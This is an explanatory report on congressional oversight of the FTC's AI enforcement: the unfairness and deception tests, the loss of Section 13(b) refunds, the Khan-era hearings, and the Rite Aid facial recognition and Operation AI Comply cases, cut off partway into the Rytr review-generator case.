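# The House Commerce Subcommittee's Oversight of the FTC's AI Enforcement

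## The subcommittee, the FTC and the law that applies to AI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law across most of the American economy and shares antitrust enforcement with the Department of Justice. It has no general AI statute, so when it acts against a company that sells or uses artificial intelligence, it relies mainly on Congress's 1938 ban on unfair and deceptive business practices.

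A subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce oversees the FTC. The subcommittee's Republicans accused Lina Khan, the Democrat who chaired the FTC from 2021 until January 2025, of stretching the agency's powers. Andrew Ferguson, the Republican whom President Trump chose to succeed her, has taken a narrower view of what the FTC should do about AI. Members have argued mostly about the FTC in general and less often about AI, so a member's criticism of the agency does not by itself show what that member thought of its AI cases.

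### One panel, three names

The subcommittee has changed its name twice since 2021. It was the Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Commerce when Khan, Phillips and colleagues testified in July 2021, and the Subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce in 2023 and 2024. Since January 2025, it has been the Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade, under a resolution of the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025). Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, chaired it while her party held the House, and Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, took over in 2023.

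The 2025 resolution gives the panel jurisdiction over consumer protection, consumer privacy, product safety, car safety and, by name, the FTC. Artificial intelligence is not on the list, and "technology generally" belongs to another subcommittee, on communications. The panel therefore deals with AI largely through its oversight of the FTC.

The subcommittee's everyday tools are hearings, letters and written questions. All of them appear in the printed record of an April 2023 hearing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Fiscal Year 2024 Federal Trade Commission Budget* (2024). Three commissioners testified, then answered further questions in writing, and Republican members complained that the agency had ignored their letters or answered them without substance. These tools are weak because, short of a subpoena, a commissioner who gives a poor answer risks little more than an uncomfortable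 hearing.

The subcommittee has more influence over the agency through legislation. It drafts and amends the bills that define what the FTC may do, but it can only forward them to the full committee, and they then need approval from both chambers and the president.

Other bodies also hold power over the FTC. The House Appropriations Committee writes the House bill that funds the agency, which is why Khan defended her budget request there. Dailymotion's *FTC Chair Lina Khan Testifies Before The House Appropriations Committee* records that session, on fiscal year 2025. Bilirakis's subcommittee could debate the FTC's funding at its own 2023 hearing, which had "budget" in its title, but it could not set the amount. Only the Senate confirms commissioners. Members of Congress do not decide cases. The commissioners vote on whether to bring a case, an administrative law judge hears it if the company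 contests it, and a federal court of appeals can review the result.

### Five seats

The FTC has five commissioners who serve seven-year terms (FTC, 2018). The president appoints them with the Senate's consent and picks one to run the agency as chair. No more than three may belong to the same party.

That cap stops one party from taking a fourth seat, but it does not guarantee the other party any seats. Three Democrats and no Republicans appeared before the subcommittee in April 2023. Three years later, after President Trump had dismissed the Democratic commissioners, the position had reversed. *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026), by the law firm Kelley Drye, described a Senate hearing at which Ferguson and his fellow Republican Mark Meador testified for the agency.

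On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the president may remove an FTC commissioner without cause, overruling a 1935 precedent that concerned the same agency. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, writes in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) that Congress could still respond by taking powers back from the FTC or by forbidding it to act without a quorum or a supermajority of its members. A bill to do either would fall within the subcommittee's jurisdiction.

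### Section 5 and its two tests

Section 5 of the FTC Act contains the general ban. It prohibits unfair methods of competition, which fall under antitrust, and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Most AI cases involve the second prohibition, under which unfairness and deception have separate tests.

In October 1983, the FTC (1983) set out its deception test in a letter to John Dingell, then chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, answering the committee's questions about its enforcement policy. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC need not show that anyone was misled. It presumes that express claims and claims about safety or whether a product works are material. A disclaimer in small print may not be enough to correct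 a false headline. The FTC generally does not treat obvious exaggeration as deceptive if ordinary buyers would not take it seriously.

The FTC's authority over unfair practices has a more contentious history. In the 1970s the agency used it against practices that it thought contrary to public policy, and according to a later FTC account, this misuse caused "consternation in Congress". After two senators asked for an explanation, the FTC (1980) issued a policy statement centred on consumer injury, and Congress wrote the core of it into the statute in 1994. A practice is now unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A small harm to a large number of people can count as substantial, though emotional distress ordinarily does not. Under the 1980 statement, the FTC also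 weighs the burdens a remedy would place on society, including weaker incentives to innovate.

To see how much the two tests differ, suppose a company sells DoseReader, an app that uses a phone camera and AI to read medicine labels aloud to blind people. The company advertises 99 per cent accuracy, but its own trials found 88 per cent.

This is a simple deception case. The claim is express, so nobody has to argue about what it meant. The company aims it at blind customers, so the FTC would ask how a reasonable blind customer would understand it, and such a customer would believe it. The claim concerns whether the product works and is safe, so the FTC would presume that it matters to buyers. The agency only has to compare the advertisement with the evidence. It could win before any customer took a wrong pill, and without deciding how accurate a label reader should be.

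Now suppose the company advertises no figure, but the app misreads the dose on one label in fifty. The FTC would have no false claim to attack and would have to argue unfairness. It could easily show substantial injury, because unwarranted health risks count as such under the 1980 statement. It could also easily show that customers had no reasonable way to avoid the injury, since they bought the app because they cannot check the label.

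The hard part is weighing the product's harm against its benefits. If the company could cheaply remove most of the errors, for example by having the app ask for another photograph when the image is blurred, the product could provide its benefits without most of the harm, and the FTC has a strong case. If one error in fifty is the best anyone can manage, and many customers would otherwise get no reading at all, the case looks weak. No fixed error rate separates lawful from unlawful. Someone has to judge what the product should have been, and people who agree about the false advertisement can still disagree about that.

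### Settlements and studies

Most companies would rather settle than litigate. The FTC (2025) describes the settlement procedure in an overview of its powers. The company signs a consent agreement without admitting liability and gives up its right to challenge the resulting order in court. The agency normally takes public comments for thirty days before it decides whether to make the order final. Once the order is final, the company faces a civil penalty for each violation.

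A consent order binds only the company that signed it. The FTC can sometimes seek penalties from other firms that knowingly copy a practice, but only if it has condemned that practice in a litigated case. When the FTC makes AI policy through settlements, it therefore signals strongly what it dislikes but creates no rule it can enforce against other companies. Consent orders can also last for decades. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, complained about their length at the April 2026 hearing and called for reform.

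The agency can also conduct studies without a law enforcement purpose. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer written questions about their business, and those that keep refusing face daily penalties. The agency may publish part of what it learns. A 6(b) study of AI chatbots and children was still under way in April 2026, according to Kelley Drye.

### The missing money

Section 5 carries no fine for a first offence. For about four decades the FTC worked around this with Section 13(b), a 1970s provision that lets it ask a federal court for an injunction, an order to stop. Courts of appeals held that a judge who could issue the injunction could also order a company to refund its customers or hand over its profits. The agency came to depend on these rulings. In 2021 it told Congress that it had refunded $11.2 billion to consumers in five years, a figure reported in the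 House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Consumer Protection and Recovery Act* (2021), a report on a bill of the same name.

The Supreme Court ended the practice on 22 April 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. A lower court had ordered a payday lender named Tucker to pay $1.27 billion, as Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021) records. The justices unanimously reversed that order. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains their reasons. Section 13(b) mentions injunctions but not money. It applies to someone who "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, which suggests that its purpose is to stop future harm. Congress had also provided for refunds in Section 19 of the Act, under conditions that would have made little sense if the FTC could already get the same money without them.

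Section 19 is still available, but it is slow. The FTC must win an administrative order, wait for it to become final, and then sue in federal court and prove that a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". The FTC might well be able to prove this about DoseReader's 99 per cent claim, since the makers' own trials contradicted it. It probably could not do so for the error rate, because carelessness is not dishonesty. The loss of Section 13(b) therefore probably matters most in unfairness cases, where the law was already least certain.

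A company may still pay for a first offence if it agrees to do so in a settlement, though it negotiates knowing the limits on what a court could order. The FTC can also seek civil penalties when a company breaks a specific FTC rule, or a statute that Congress treats in the same way, such as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The FTC could in principle write a rule on AI products, so that first offences against it would carry penalties. It would first have to show that the practice it wants to regulate is prevalent and hold hearings with limited cross-examination.

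Both parties say they want to fix Section 13(b). FTC commissioners raised the problem with the subcommittee as early as May 2019, before the Supreme Court ruled, and all five asked for a fix in 2020. The bill that followed, H.R. 2668, would have let courts order refunds and the surrender of profits for violations up to ten years old, including in pending cases. LexBlog noted that the parties agreed on the need for a fix but not on the text. Republicans objected that the process was too fast and that the bill applied to past conduct and reached beyond outright fraud. They preferred a five-year limit, according to the trade association ACA International (2021). Bilirakis proposed an amendment, listed by the House Rules Committee, that would have allowed recovery only in cases that met a reasonable-person test.

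The disagreement over that test matters most for AI. The US Chamber of Commerce argued for carrying over Section 19's standard because it believed only clear violations should cost a company money. Several witnesses before Congress replied that the FTC needs flexibility to recover what consumers have lost. With that standard, the FTC could probably obtain refunds again for false claims about AI, but not for many novel harms that no court had yet called unlawful. Without it, a company could owe years of revenue for a practice it had honestly believed was legal.

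The subcommittee forwarded the bill by voice vote in May 2021, after Democrats blocked two Republican motions to postpone it. The full committee approved it by 30 votes to 22. The House passed it in July by 221 to 205, with two Republicans in favour (Kragie, 2021, *House Votes To Restore FTC Disgorgement Authority*). It never became law. At the Senate hearing in April 2026, Ferguson said he had been imploring both chambers to act since his confirmation hearing in 2023. Maria Cantwell, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, introduced a new bill soon afterwards.

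### What Congress has added for AI

As of early December 2026, no federal statute gives the FTC general authority over AI. Ferguson told senators in April that the agency would enforce existing law against fraud, misrepresentation and harm to children, but that it was not a "general AI regulator" unless Congress made it one. By September lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development, though McDaniel (2026) cautioned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that progress might be slow. The subcommittee took an early step in the legislative process in 2026 when it sent an Open-Source AI Leadership Act to the full committee, one of twelve bills it forwarded in a single session, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2026).

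Congress has given the agency a narrower role on AI. The appropriations law for fiscal year 2021 required it to report on how AI might help combat online harms, but this involved no enforcement. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Justice Department prosecutes the crime, and the FTC enforces the removal requirement.

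Congress chose to treat a platform's failure to comply as a breach of an FTC rule, so civil penalties apply from the first offence. Meador illustrated why this matters in April 2026, when he testified about a recent case over the distribution of intimate images without consent. The FTC had won an injunction but could not obtain what he put at millions of dollars in compensation for the victims. Civil penalties would not have compensated them either, because that money goes to the Treasury. The Act's removal duty applies only to platforms that host users' posts, so the FTC must still rely on Section 5 against a company that only makes the image generator.

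## The 2023 and 2024 hearings with Lina Khan

Lina Khan testified before the subcommittee in July 2021, April 2023 and July 2024. Democrats ran the first hearing, a few weeks after she took office, and combined it with work on pending bills. Republicans ran the other two, which were formally about the FTC's budget. At those hearings, members mostly argued about how Khan was running the agency, and AI was a small part of that argument.

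### The mission statement

The longest-running dispute was over how the FTC described its mission. The agency used to say that it protected consumers and competition "without unduly burdening legitimate business activity", but it dropped that phrase under Khan. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who chaired the full committee in 2023 and 2024, said she had first challenged Khan about this in July 2021. The committee asked for an explanation in a letter that December, and Khan replied that the agency was still considering public comments.

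Rodgers returned to the subject at the hearing on 18 April 2023, according to the transcript published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee. She called the phrase a guardrail against government overreach and said the FTC had removed it just as businesses were trying to reopen after the pandemic. Tim Walberg, a Michigan Republican, thought the change meant companies should consider themselves guilty until they proved otherwise.

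Khan answered that the words were still in the agency's strategic plan. She said a staff working group had wanted a mission statement about whom the FTC protects and which laws it enforces. In her written replies after the 2024 hearing, *FTC Chair Khan’s Responses to Additional Questions for the Record* (Khan, 2024), she added that the aim had been to shorten a 24-word sentence. One public comment had supported the change and several had opposed it.

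The edit could not change the law, which still requires the FTC to weigh harm against benefits in every unfairness case. But a mission statement can influence which cases staff propose, and saving a few words was a weak justification for cutting the one clause businesses cared about. Republicans treated the deletion as a sign of Khan's attitude, and her explanation gave them little reason to change their minds.

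### The Republican case in April 2023

Bilirakis opened the 2023 hearing by saying that some people now questioned whether the FTC should exist. He said he was not one of them, but he thought Khan had diverted the agency from protecting consumers to "progressive pursuits". Americans had reported losing $8.8 billion to fraud in 2022, 30 per cent more than the year before, while the FTC's staff worked on merger reviews and new rules.

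Khan replied that the FTC had brought more than 60 cases against scams since she joined, and that the loss of Section 13(b) had made it harder to get victims their money back. Figures she gave the subcommittee in September 2024 partly support each side. She estimated that fewer than 25 people, under 2 per cent of the workforce, did most of the work on eight proposed rules, so rulemaking is unlikely to have taken many staff away from fraud cases. But the agency had brought 48 consumer protection actions in the fiscal year to 10 September, compared with an average of 58 a year over the previous four years.

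Republicans also said the FTC kept losing in court. Kelly Armstrong of North Dakota argued that the agency was pursuing novel legal theories and treating winning as secondary. He cited its failed attempt to stop Meta from buying a fitness start-up and its loss before its own administrative judge over Illumina's purchase of Grail, which makes a cancer-detection test. The commissioners had overruled that judge shortly before the hearing.

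Later events undercut the Grail example. In *Opening Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, Bedoya (2024) told the subcommittee in July 2024 that a court had agreed with the FTC the previous December and that Illumina had soon announced plans to unwind the purchase. Khan later claimed a success rate above 93 per cent in merger enforcement. She counted settlements and abandoned deals as wins, which is reasonable if the aim is to stop harmful mergers. But her figure does not answer Armstrong's point about how judges receive new theories, because judges never rule on those theories when a company abandons its deal.

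A third complaint concerned warning letters. The week before the hearing, the FTC had notified nearly 700 companies that deceptive or unsubstantiated product claims could cost them more than $50,000 per violation, according to Kelley Drye's *Overreach, Data Privacy & More*. The letters help the FTC seek penalties from firms that knowingly copy a condemned practice, since a recipient cannot easily claim ignorance. Rodgers objected that the FTC was sending them to businesses that had done nothing wrong, and Greg Pence of Indiana called the practice a dangerous precedent.

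Khan said that telling companies what the law forbids is good government, and that the FTC had not lost a case over these notices. The notices are also one of the few ways to penalize a first offence under Section 5. The Republicans' objection to the publicity was stronger, because the agency published the recipients' names and readers could easily mistake the list for accusations.

Khan had more trouble with questions about management. Both Republican commissioners, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, had left, and Wilson had published an article accusing Khan of disregarding the rule of law. In a staff survey, the share of employees who thought senior leaders maintained high standards of honesty and integrity had fallen from 87 per cent in 2020 to 49 per cent in 2022. Khan conceded that "there were things we could have done better or differently" early in her tenure and said she was working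 to find the causes.

Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, said Republicans simply disliked the FTC's enforcement role and would "gut" it at consumers' expense. He pointed out that the agency had fewer employees than it had 45 years earlier, when the economy was smaller and a deceptive advertising case often involved a single print or television ad. He and Schakowsky both argued that large technology companies were attacking Khan because she was trying to restrain them. Pallone noted that a federal judge had rejected a motion for her recusal. Schakowsky said the agency had returned more than $670 million to defrauded consumers in two years. They made a good case for the FTC's work, but neither addressed the staff survey.

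The two parties agreed on some issues. Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican and pharmacist, thanked Khan for studying the middlemen who manage drug benefits. Neal Dunn of Florida wanted the FTC to investigate whether large chains were squeezing rural grocers. Marx (2023), in *GOP lawmakers question Khan, other commissioners about FTC record*, described the tone as mostly polite but thought Republicans seemed to oppose more funding.

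The FTC had asked for $590 million for fiscal year 2024, about $160 million more than it was receiving, and planned to add 310 staff. Rodgers said she would not consider more money or authority until Khan had convinced the committee that protecting Americans came first. Congress eventually provided $425.7 million, 1 per cent less than the year before.

### The unpaid AI experts

AI first came up at the 2023 hearing in a dispute about hiring. Under Khan, the FTC had expanded its use of unpaid outside consultants, and its inspector general audited the programme in August 2022. Bilirakis said the audit had found weak controls and academics doing work that the law reserves for federal employees. He added that all three of the audit's recommendations were still open.

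Khan said the agency had dealt with them and that the experts were helping with work on AI and children's privacy, areas in which the FTC needed technical knowledge. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, then asked how the FTC had chosen the experts. Khan confirmed that it had not advertised the positions. It had approached people with the skills it lacked, including AI specialists, which she said the regulations allowed. Cammack thought the arrangement was "ripe" for corruption or for recruiting people who would carry out a political agenda. She asked for the consultants' communications with Khan's office.

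Khan told the subcommittee in 2024 that the inspector general had found no violations of law and had closed all three recommendations by April 2023, the month of that year's hearing. That settles the complaint about unfinished reforms but not Cammack's, because an agency can follow the hiring rules and still choose only people who share its chair's views. Neither Republican questioned whether the FTC should be working on AI. Khan raised the subject herself, to explain why she needed outsiders.

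The FTC opened an Office of Technology in early 2023 to employ technologists. In 2024, Bilirakis called it "very odd" that the agency wanted nine more staff for technology and only three more economists. Khan replied that the technology office had fewer than 20 people, while the Bureau of Economics had 120.

### Clarke's questions about AI

Twenty-four members questioned the commissioners over almost three hours in April 2023. Only Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, asked directly about AI.

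Clarke began with algorithms that make important decisions about people and can discriminate by race or sex. The FTC had started work in August 2022 on a possible rule about "commercial surveillance", its term for the mass collection of personal data, and had asked for comments on automated decision-making. Clarke asked Khan to commit to addressing algorithmic discrimination in that rule. Khan called the problem "a huge concern" but made no commitment. She said staff were still reviewing thousands of comments and would see whether the agency could move forward.

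Clarke then asked about scammers who were using ChatGPT to write phishing messages and other tools to fake people's voices. Khan said AI could "turbocharge" fraud, and that the FTC had warned companies that they might be liable for AI tools "effectively being designed to deceive people". That description may fit a voice cloner sold to fraudsters, but ChatGPT is a general product that some people misuse. Khan did not say when its maker would be responsible, so she answered only part of the question.

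Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two other Democratic commissioners, said there was "a lot of noise around AI" and that the FTC should apply its existing powers without being deterred by its novelty. Alvaro Bedoya, the other, disputed the industry's claim that AI was unregulated. He said that the ban on unfair and deceptive practices applied to it, as did civil rights and credit laws, and that a company could not escape responsibility by saying its algorithm was a black box.

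Bedoya was right about liability under Section 5, since neither the deception test nor the unfairness test depends on whether a company understood its own product. Honest ignorance of how an algorithm works might still save the company money, because it would make it harder for the FTC to prove the dishonesty that Section 19 requires for refunds.

Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, asked about the FTC's case against Passport, a car dealer the agency had accused of charging Black and Latino customers higher fees than white ones. Khan explained that the FTC had treated this as an unfair practice because the extra fees were a substantial injury, customers could not reasonably avoid them, and the discrimination had no offsetting benefits. The case suggests how the agency might have treated a discriminatory algorithm, since the same argument would have applied if software had set the fees. The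 argument would be harder to make against a system that had real benefits but made more mistakes about some groups than others.

Republicans said little about any of this, but they objected to the surveillance rule. Rodgers complained that the FTC had announced it weeks after the committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. Khan promised to suspend work on the rule if Congress enacted its own law. As Clarke described it, the committee's bill would have banned discriminatory uses of personal data and required companies to assess the effects of their algorithms. Given the vote, most of the committee's Republicans must have supported those provisions. They objected to the FTC writing such rules before Congress did.

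The subcommittee also entered several AI documents into the hearing record by unanimous consent. They included a February 2023 FTC blog post, "Keep your AI claims in check", and a complaint about OpenAI that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had sent to the FTC in March. No member discussed either document aloud.

Kelley Drye's topic-by-topic summary of the hearing ranged from franchises to car dealers to European competition law without mentioning AI, which fairly reflects the day's discussion. The FTC also had less AI enforcement to criticise at that point, since it did not announce its cases against Amazon's Alexa and Rite Aid until later in 2023.

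### Five commissioners in July 2024

All five FTC commissioners testified at the next hearing, on 9 July 2024. By then the Senate had confirmed two Republican commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson. FedScoop reported that the hearing was before the subcommittee on communications and technology, but the commissioners addressed their statements to Bilirakis's panel.

The agency's finances had worsened. It was requesting $535 million for fiscal year 2025, $55 million less than it had sought a year earlier but about a quarter more than it was receiving. The House Appropriations Committee had just voted to cut its budget to $388.7 million. Khan (2024), in *Testimony of Chair Lina M. Khan*, called the proposed cut "devastating" and said it would force the agency to furlough staff and probably lay some off.

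In *Commissioner Slaughter Opening Statement*, Slaughter (2024) said that even with a 1 per cent budget increase, a pay rise that Congress had not funded would absorb the money, and the FTC would have less capacity to tackle "AI-fueled fraud", robocalls and scams against veterans. With a 10 per cent cut, she said, fraud would "multiply unchecked". In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) did not endorse a figure, but he too asked Congress to remember, when setting the budget, that the agency could do nothing without its staff.

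Khan also made a less persuasive argument for more money, estimating that each dollar spent on the FTC in fiscal year 2023 had brought the public $14 in benefits. A year earlier, the agency had estimated $30 for 2022. Both estimates combine money recovered with savings that the FTC attributes to its own enforcement, so they depend heavily on a few large cases and on the agency's assumptions.

The commissioners gave AI more space in their prepared statements in 2024 than in 2023. Khan devoted a section to it, describing cases against companies that had made false promises about AI investment tools and others over the data used to train algorithms. In the Alexa case, the FTC had accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely and using them to improve its speech recognition. Khan concluded that wanting training data does not excuse a company from children's privacy law. The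 FTC had also made some companies delete algorithms they had built with improperly obtained data. Bedoya's example was the case over Rite Aid's facial recognition system, which he called "a major case on algorithmic fairness".

Holyoak (2024), in *Prepared Statement of Melissa Holyoak*, was more positive about AI. She said it could help consumers and make American businesses more effective, though it could also help fraudsters, and that she was committed to applying existing law to it. She and Khan both praised the FTC's Voice Cloning Challenge, a competition for ways to detect or prevent scams that use faked voices. Holyoak pointed out that voice cloning can also help people who have lost their voices.

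Ferguson did not mention AI. He called the power of the largest technology companies "the fundamental competition question of our day" and wanted the FTC to examine how social media platforms had removed users in 2020. Neither he nor Holyoak was a commissioner when the agency settled with Rite Aid, and their statements do not show how they would have voted on that case.

The commissioners disagreed more clearly over rules. Holyoak said the agency was at its best when "enforcing the law, not writing it", although she had voted to update several existing rules. Ferguson accused the majority of "a rash of major rulemakings" while the Supreme Court was reducing agencies' powers. He focused mostly on a ban on noncompete clauses, but he also listed a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. Khan had presented that rule as a defence against AI-assisted fraud and wanted to extend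 it to the impersonation of individuals. A general objection to rulemaking therefore mattered for AI enforcement, because a rule lets the FTC seek penalties and refunds that it usually cannot seek under Section 5 alone.

### What Republicans asked afterwards

The written questions that followed the 2024 hearing also show members' priorities. Rodgers sent 16, covering hiring, leaks to the press, office space and a merger between handbag companies, and only one was about AI. In the first 22 of Bilirakis's questions, AI appeared only in a list of 15 policy statements that he thought had wasted staff time. One of these dealt with facial recognition and other biometric technology, and another with competition in generative AI. He asked how many hours each had taken but did not object to their content. Khan replied that only a small percentage of staff worked on such statements, but did not provide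 the hours.

Bilirakis made a broader argument that could apply to AI. He accused the FTC of bringing a case on an unexpected theory, then issuing guidance that the law had always prohibited the conduct, and finally proposing a rule against it. He asked why a rule was necessary if the conduct was already illegal. His examples came from employment contracts and subscriptions, but Khan used AI in her reply, citing guidance that there is no AI exemption from existing law. She wrote that agencies may proceed by individual cases or by rules, and that rules are useful when violations are widespread.

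Her answer works well for fraud, because a company that lies about its AI product needs no guidance to know that lying is illegal. Bilirakis's complaint is stronger when the FTC relies on unfairness, because a company may not be able to tell in advance how much harm, or how many errors, the agency will tolerate.

Rodgers's one question about AI was what standards the FTC used to measure bias. An FTC blog post had warned businesses not to use automated tools with "biased or discriminatory impacts". Khan replied that the post linked to an earlier one about the FTC Act and two laws on credit and credit reporting. She did not say how the agency measured bias, so a company testing a hiring or security system would still not have known which differences between groups the FTC considered unlawful, or how large they had to be.

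## The Rite Aid and Operation AI Comply cases

The Rite Aid case was an obvious test of Rodgers's question about bias. Seven months before Khan's last hearing, the FTC accused the pharmacy chain of unfairness because its facial recognition system kept mistaking innocent customers for shoplifters. The agency's next group of AI cases, Operation AI Comply, dealt mainly with false promises. The exception was a complaint against Rytr, whose software wrote product reviews. The commissioners split along party lines on that case, and the FTC cancelled the resulting order about a year after making it final.

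### Facial recognition at Rite Aid

Rite Aid used facial recognition between 2012 and 2020, eventually in hundreds of stores. According to the complaint the FTC (2023) filed in federal court on 19 December 2023, the company built a database of "persons of interest", mostly people it suspected of crimes in its stores, with at least tens of thousands of entries. Staff took the pictures for the database from security cameras and mobile phones, and sometimes from driving licences. Rite Aid trained its security employees to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the pictures indefinitely.

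Cameras then captured the faces of people entering or walking around a store. Software compared each face with the database and calculated a confidence score for how likely it was that two pictures showed the same person. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its suppliers, employees received an alert on their work phones. The alert included both pictures and an instruction, but usually not the score, so employees could not tell how weak a match was.

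For most entries, Rite Aid instructed employees to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. When the instruction was only to observe someone or offer customer service, employees recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it.

The FTC said the company had skipped basic precautions at every stage:

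- **Risk:** Rite Aid did not consider what a false match could do to a customer. An internal presentation on expanding the system named a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".
- **Accuracy:** It never tested the software or asked either supplier for test results, although the first supplier's contract disclaimed responsibility for misidentification.
- **Picture quality:** It set standards for the database and then regularly used blurred or badly lit pictures.
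- **Training:** Its policy called for an hour or two of training, but it seldom checked that employees had received any. The materials said little or nothing about false matches.
- **Monitoring:** Employees recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020.

Even with such poor records, employees logged thousands of false matches in those eight months. Many others were evident from the stores' locations. More than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the database. A picture uploaded in the Bronx in May 2020 set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99 per cent of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded the outcomes of fewer than 3 per cent of those alerts, and all the recorded ones were false matches.

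About 80 per cent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 per cent of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. Alerts were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, as were alerts for entries with typically female names. In one store, employees called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her with a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". In another, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

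The statistical evidence of bias is indirect. The FTC compared neighbourhoods and names but gave no false-match rate for any racial group. Rite Aid had not kept the records needed to calculate one. The FTC's press release presented a higher rate of false matches in Black and Asian areas as a finding, although in the complaint the FTC had inferred it from the scores. The case therefore left Rodgers's question about standards unanswered, but it showed companies that the FTC might hold them responsible for never checking.

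### Was Rite Aid's system unfair?

The unfairness test first requires substantial injury. Humiliation alone would not ordinarily count, but Rite Aid's employees also searched people, called the police and turned away customers who had come for medicine. The FTC could point to people who had suffered these concrete harms.

Customers also could not reasonably avoid the injury. They did not know about the system, and an innocent person could not have removed a stranger's picture from the database.

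The FTC said least about the system's benefits, asserting in one sentence that they did not outweigh the harm. It did not estimate how much theft the system had prevented. Less theft could mean lower prices and safer stores, so this was a real omission. An estimate probably would not have changed the outcome for Rite Aid, because the agency objected more to the missing precautions than to facial recognition itself. Rite Aid could have shown employees the confidence score, or deleted a picture after dozens of bad matches, at little cost and without losing the system's benefits.

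Rite Aid settled under an order that bans it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The company must delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. If it later uses another automated biometric system to track customers or flag them as security risks, it must put safeguards in place and stop using the system if it cannot control the risks to them. It must also tell people when it adds them to the system's database or acts against them because of a match, and investigate their complaints.

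The settlement also covered a separate accusation that Rite Aid had violated a 2010 FTC order on data security, so it requires outside assessments of the company's security programme and a yearly certification from its chief executive. The FTC had asked the court for an injunction and did not specifically seek money from Rite Aid, which had filed for bankruptcy in October 2023. The judge entered the order on 26 February 2024, according to the FTC.

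ABC7's *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores* reported that Rite Aid said it was pleased to settle but "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations. Because the company did not contest the case, no court decided whether the allegations were true or amounted to unfairness.

The commissioners approved the case 3-0, but no Republican sat on the Commission at the time, so the vote is not evidence of bipartisan support. After the settlement, the subcommittee held one hearing with Khan, in July 2024. Bedoya brought up Rite Aid there, but Rodgers did not ask about the case in her written questions, nor did Bilirakis in his first 22.

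### Four cases about false promises

The FTC (2024) announced Operation AI Comply on 25 September 2024, eleven weeks after that hearing. Khan did not testify before the subcommittee again, so its members never questioned her about the operation at a hearing. All five commissioners voted for four of the operation's five cases.

DoNotPay sold a chatbot as a substitute for a lawyer. According to the National Law Review, it promised that customers could "sue for assault without a lawyer" and produce "perfectly valid legal documents". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024) also highlighted this failure.

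DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limitations. The FTC's final order is dated 17 January 2025. The case closely resembles the false accuracy claim for DoseReader.

The other three companies sold business opportunities. Customers paid for online shops that AI would supposedly help make profitable:

- **Ascend Ecom** promised a five-figure monthly income by the second year, according to PC Gamer's *Operation AI Comply has come out swinging against five companies*. It charged customers tens of thousands of dollars, and the FTC put their losses at $25 million or more, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported.
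- **Ecommerce Empire Builders** offered to help people build an "AI-powered Ecommerce Empire". Training cost nearly $2,000 and a ready-made shop cost tens of thousands, according to *U.S. Federal Trade Commission launches Operation AI Comply*. The FTC said the promised income was false and that the company's contracts forbade customers to criticise it, DataGuidance noted.
- **FBA Machine** advertised guaranteed income from online shops that used AI software. The FTC alleged that customers had lost more than $15.9 million.

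These three cases were a familiar kind of fraud, in which buyers pay in advance for a business and never receive the promised income. AI was mostly a sales pitch. The FTC's *Operation AI Comply* (2024) cites the Business Opportunity Rule, which requires sellers to have evidence for their earnings claims, for all three. Having a specific rule to cite also allowed the FTC to seek refunds and penalties.

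Federal courts temporarily halted Ascend and Ecommerce Empire Builders while the cases proceeded. An August 2025 update to *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* (Werner, 2024) reported that both had since been permanently banned from selling business opportunities and had to give up assets for refunds. Their customers allegedly lost more than $35 million. FBA Machine shut down permanently in July 2025, and its operators also had to give up assets. Ferguson was running the agency by then, so the change of chair did not end these cases.

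### The review writer

Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 templates for text such as emails, blog posts and advertisements. One template produced "testimonials and reviews". For $29 a month, a subscriber could generate unlimited text with any template.

According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, a user of the review tool chose a language, a tone and a level of creativity, then typed a few words. Someone who entered "this product" and "dog shampoo" received a review written as if by a delighted owner whose dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat, though the user had supplied none of those details.

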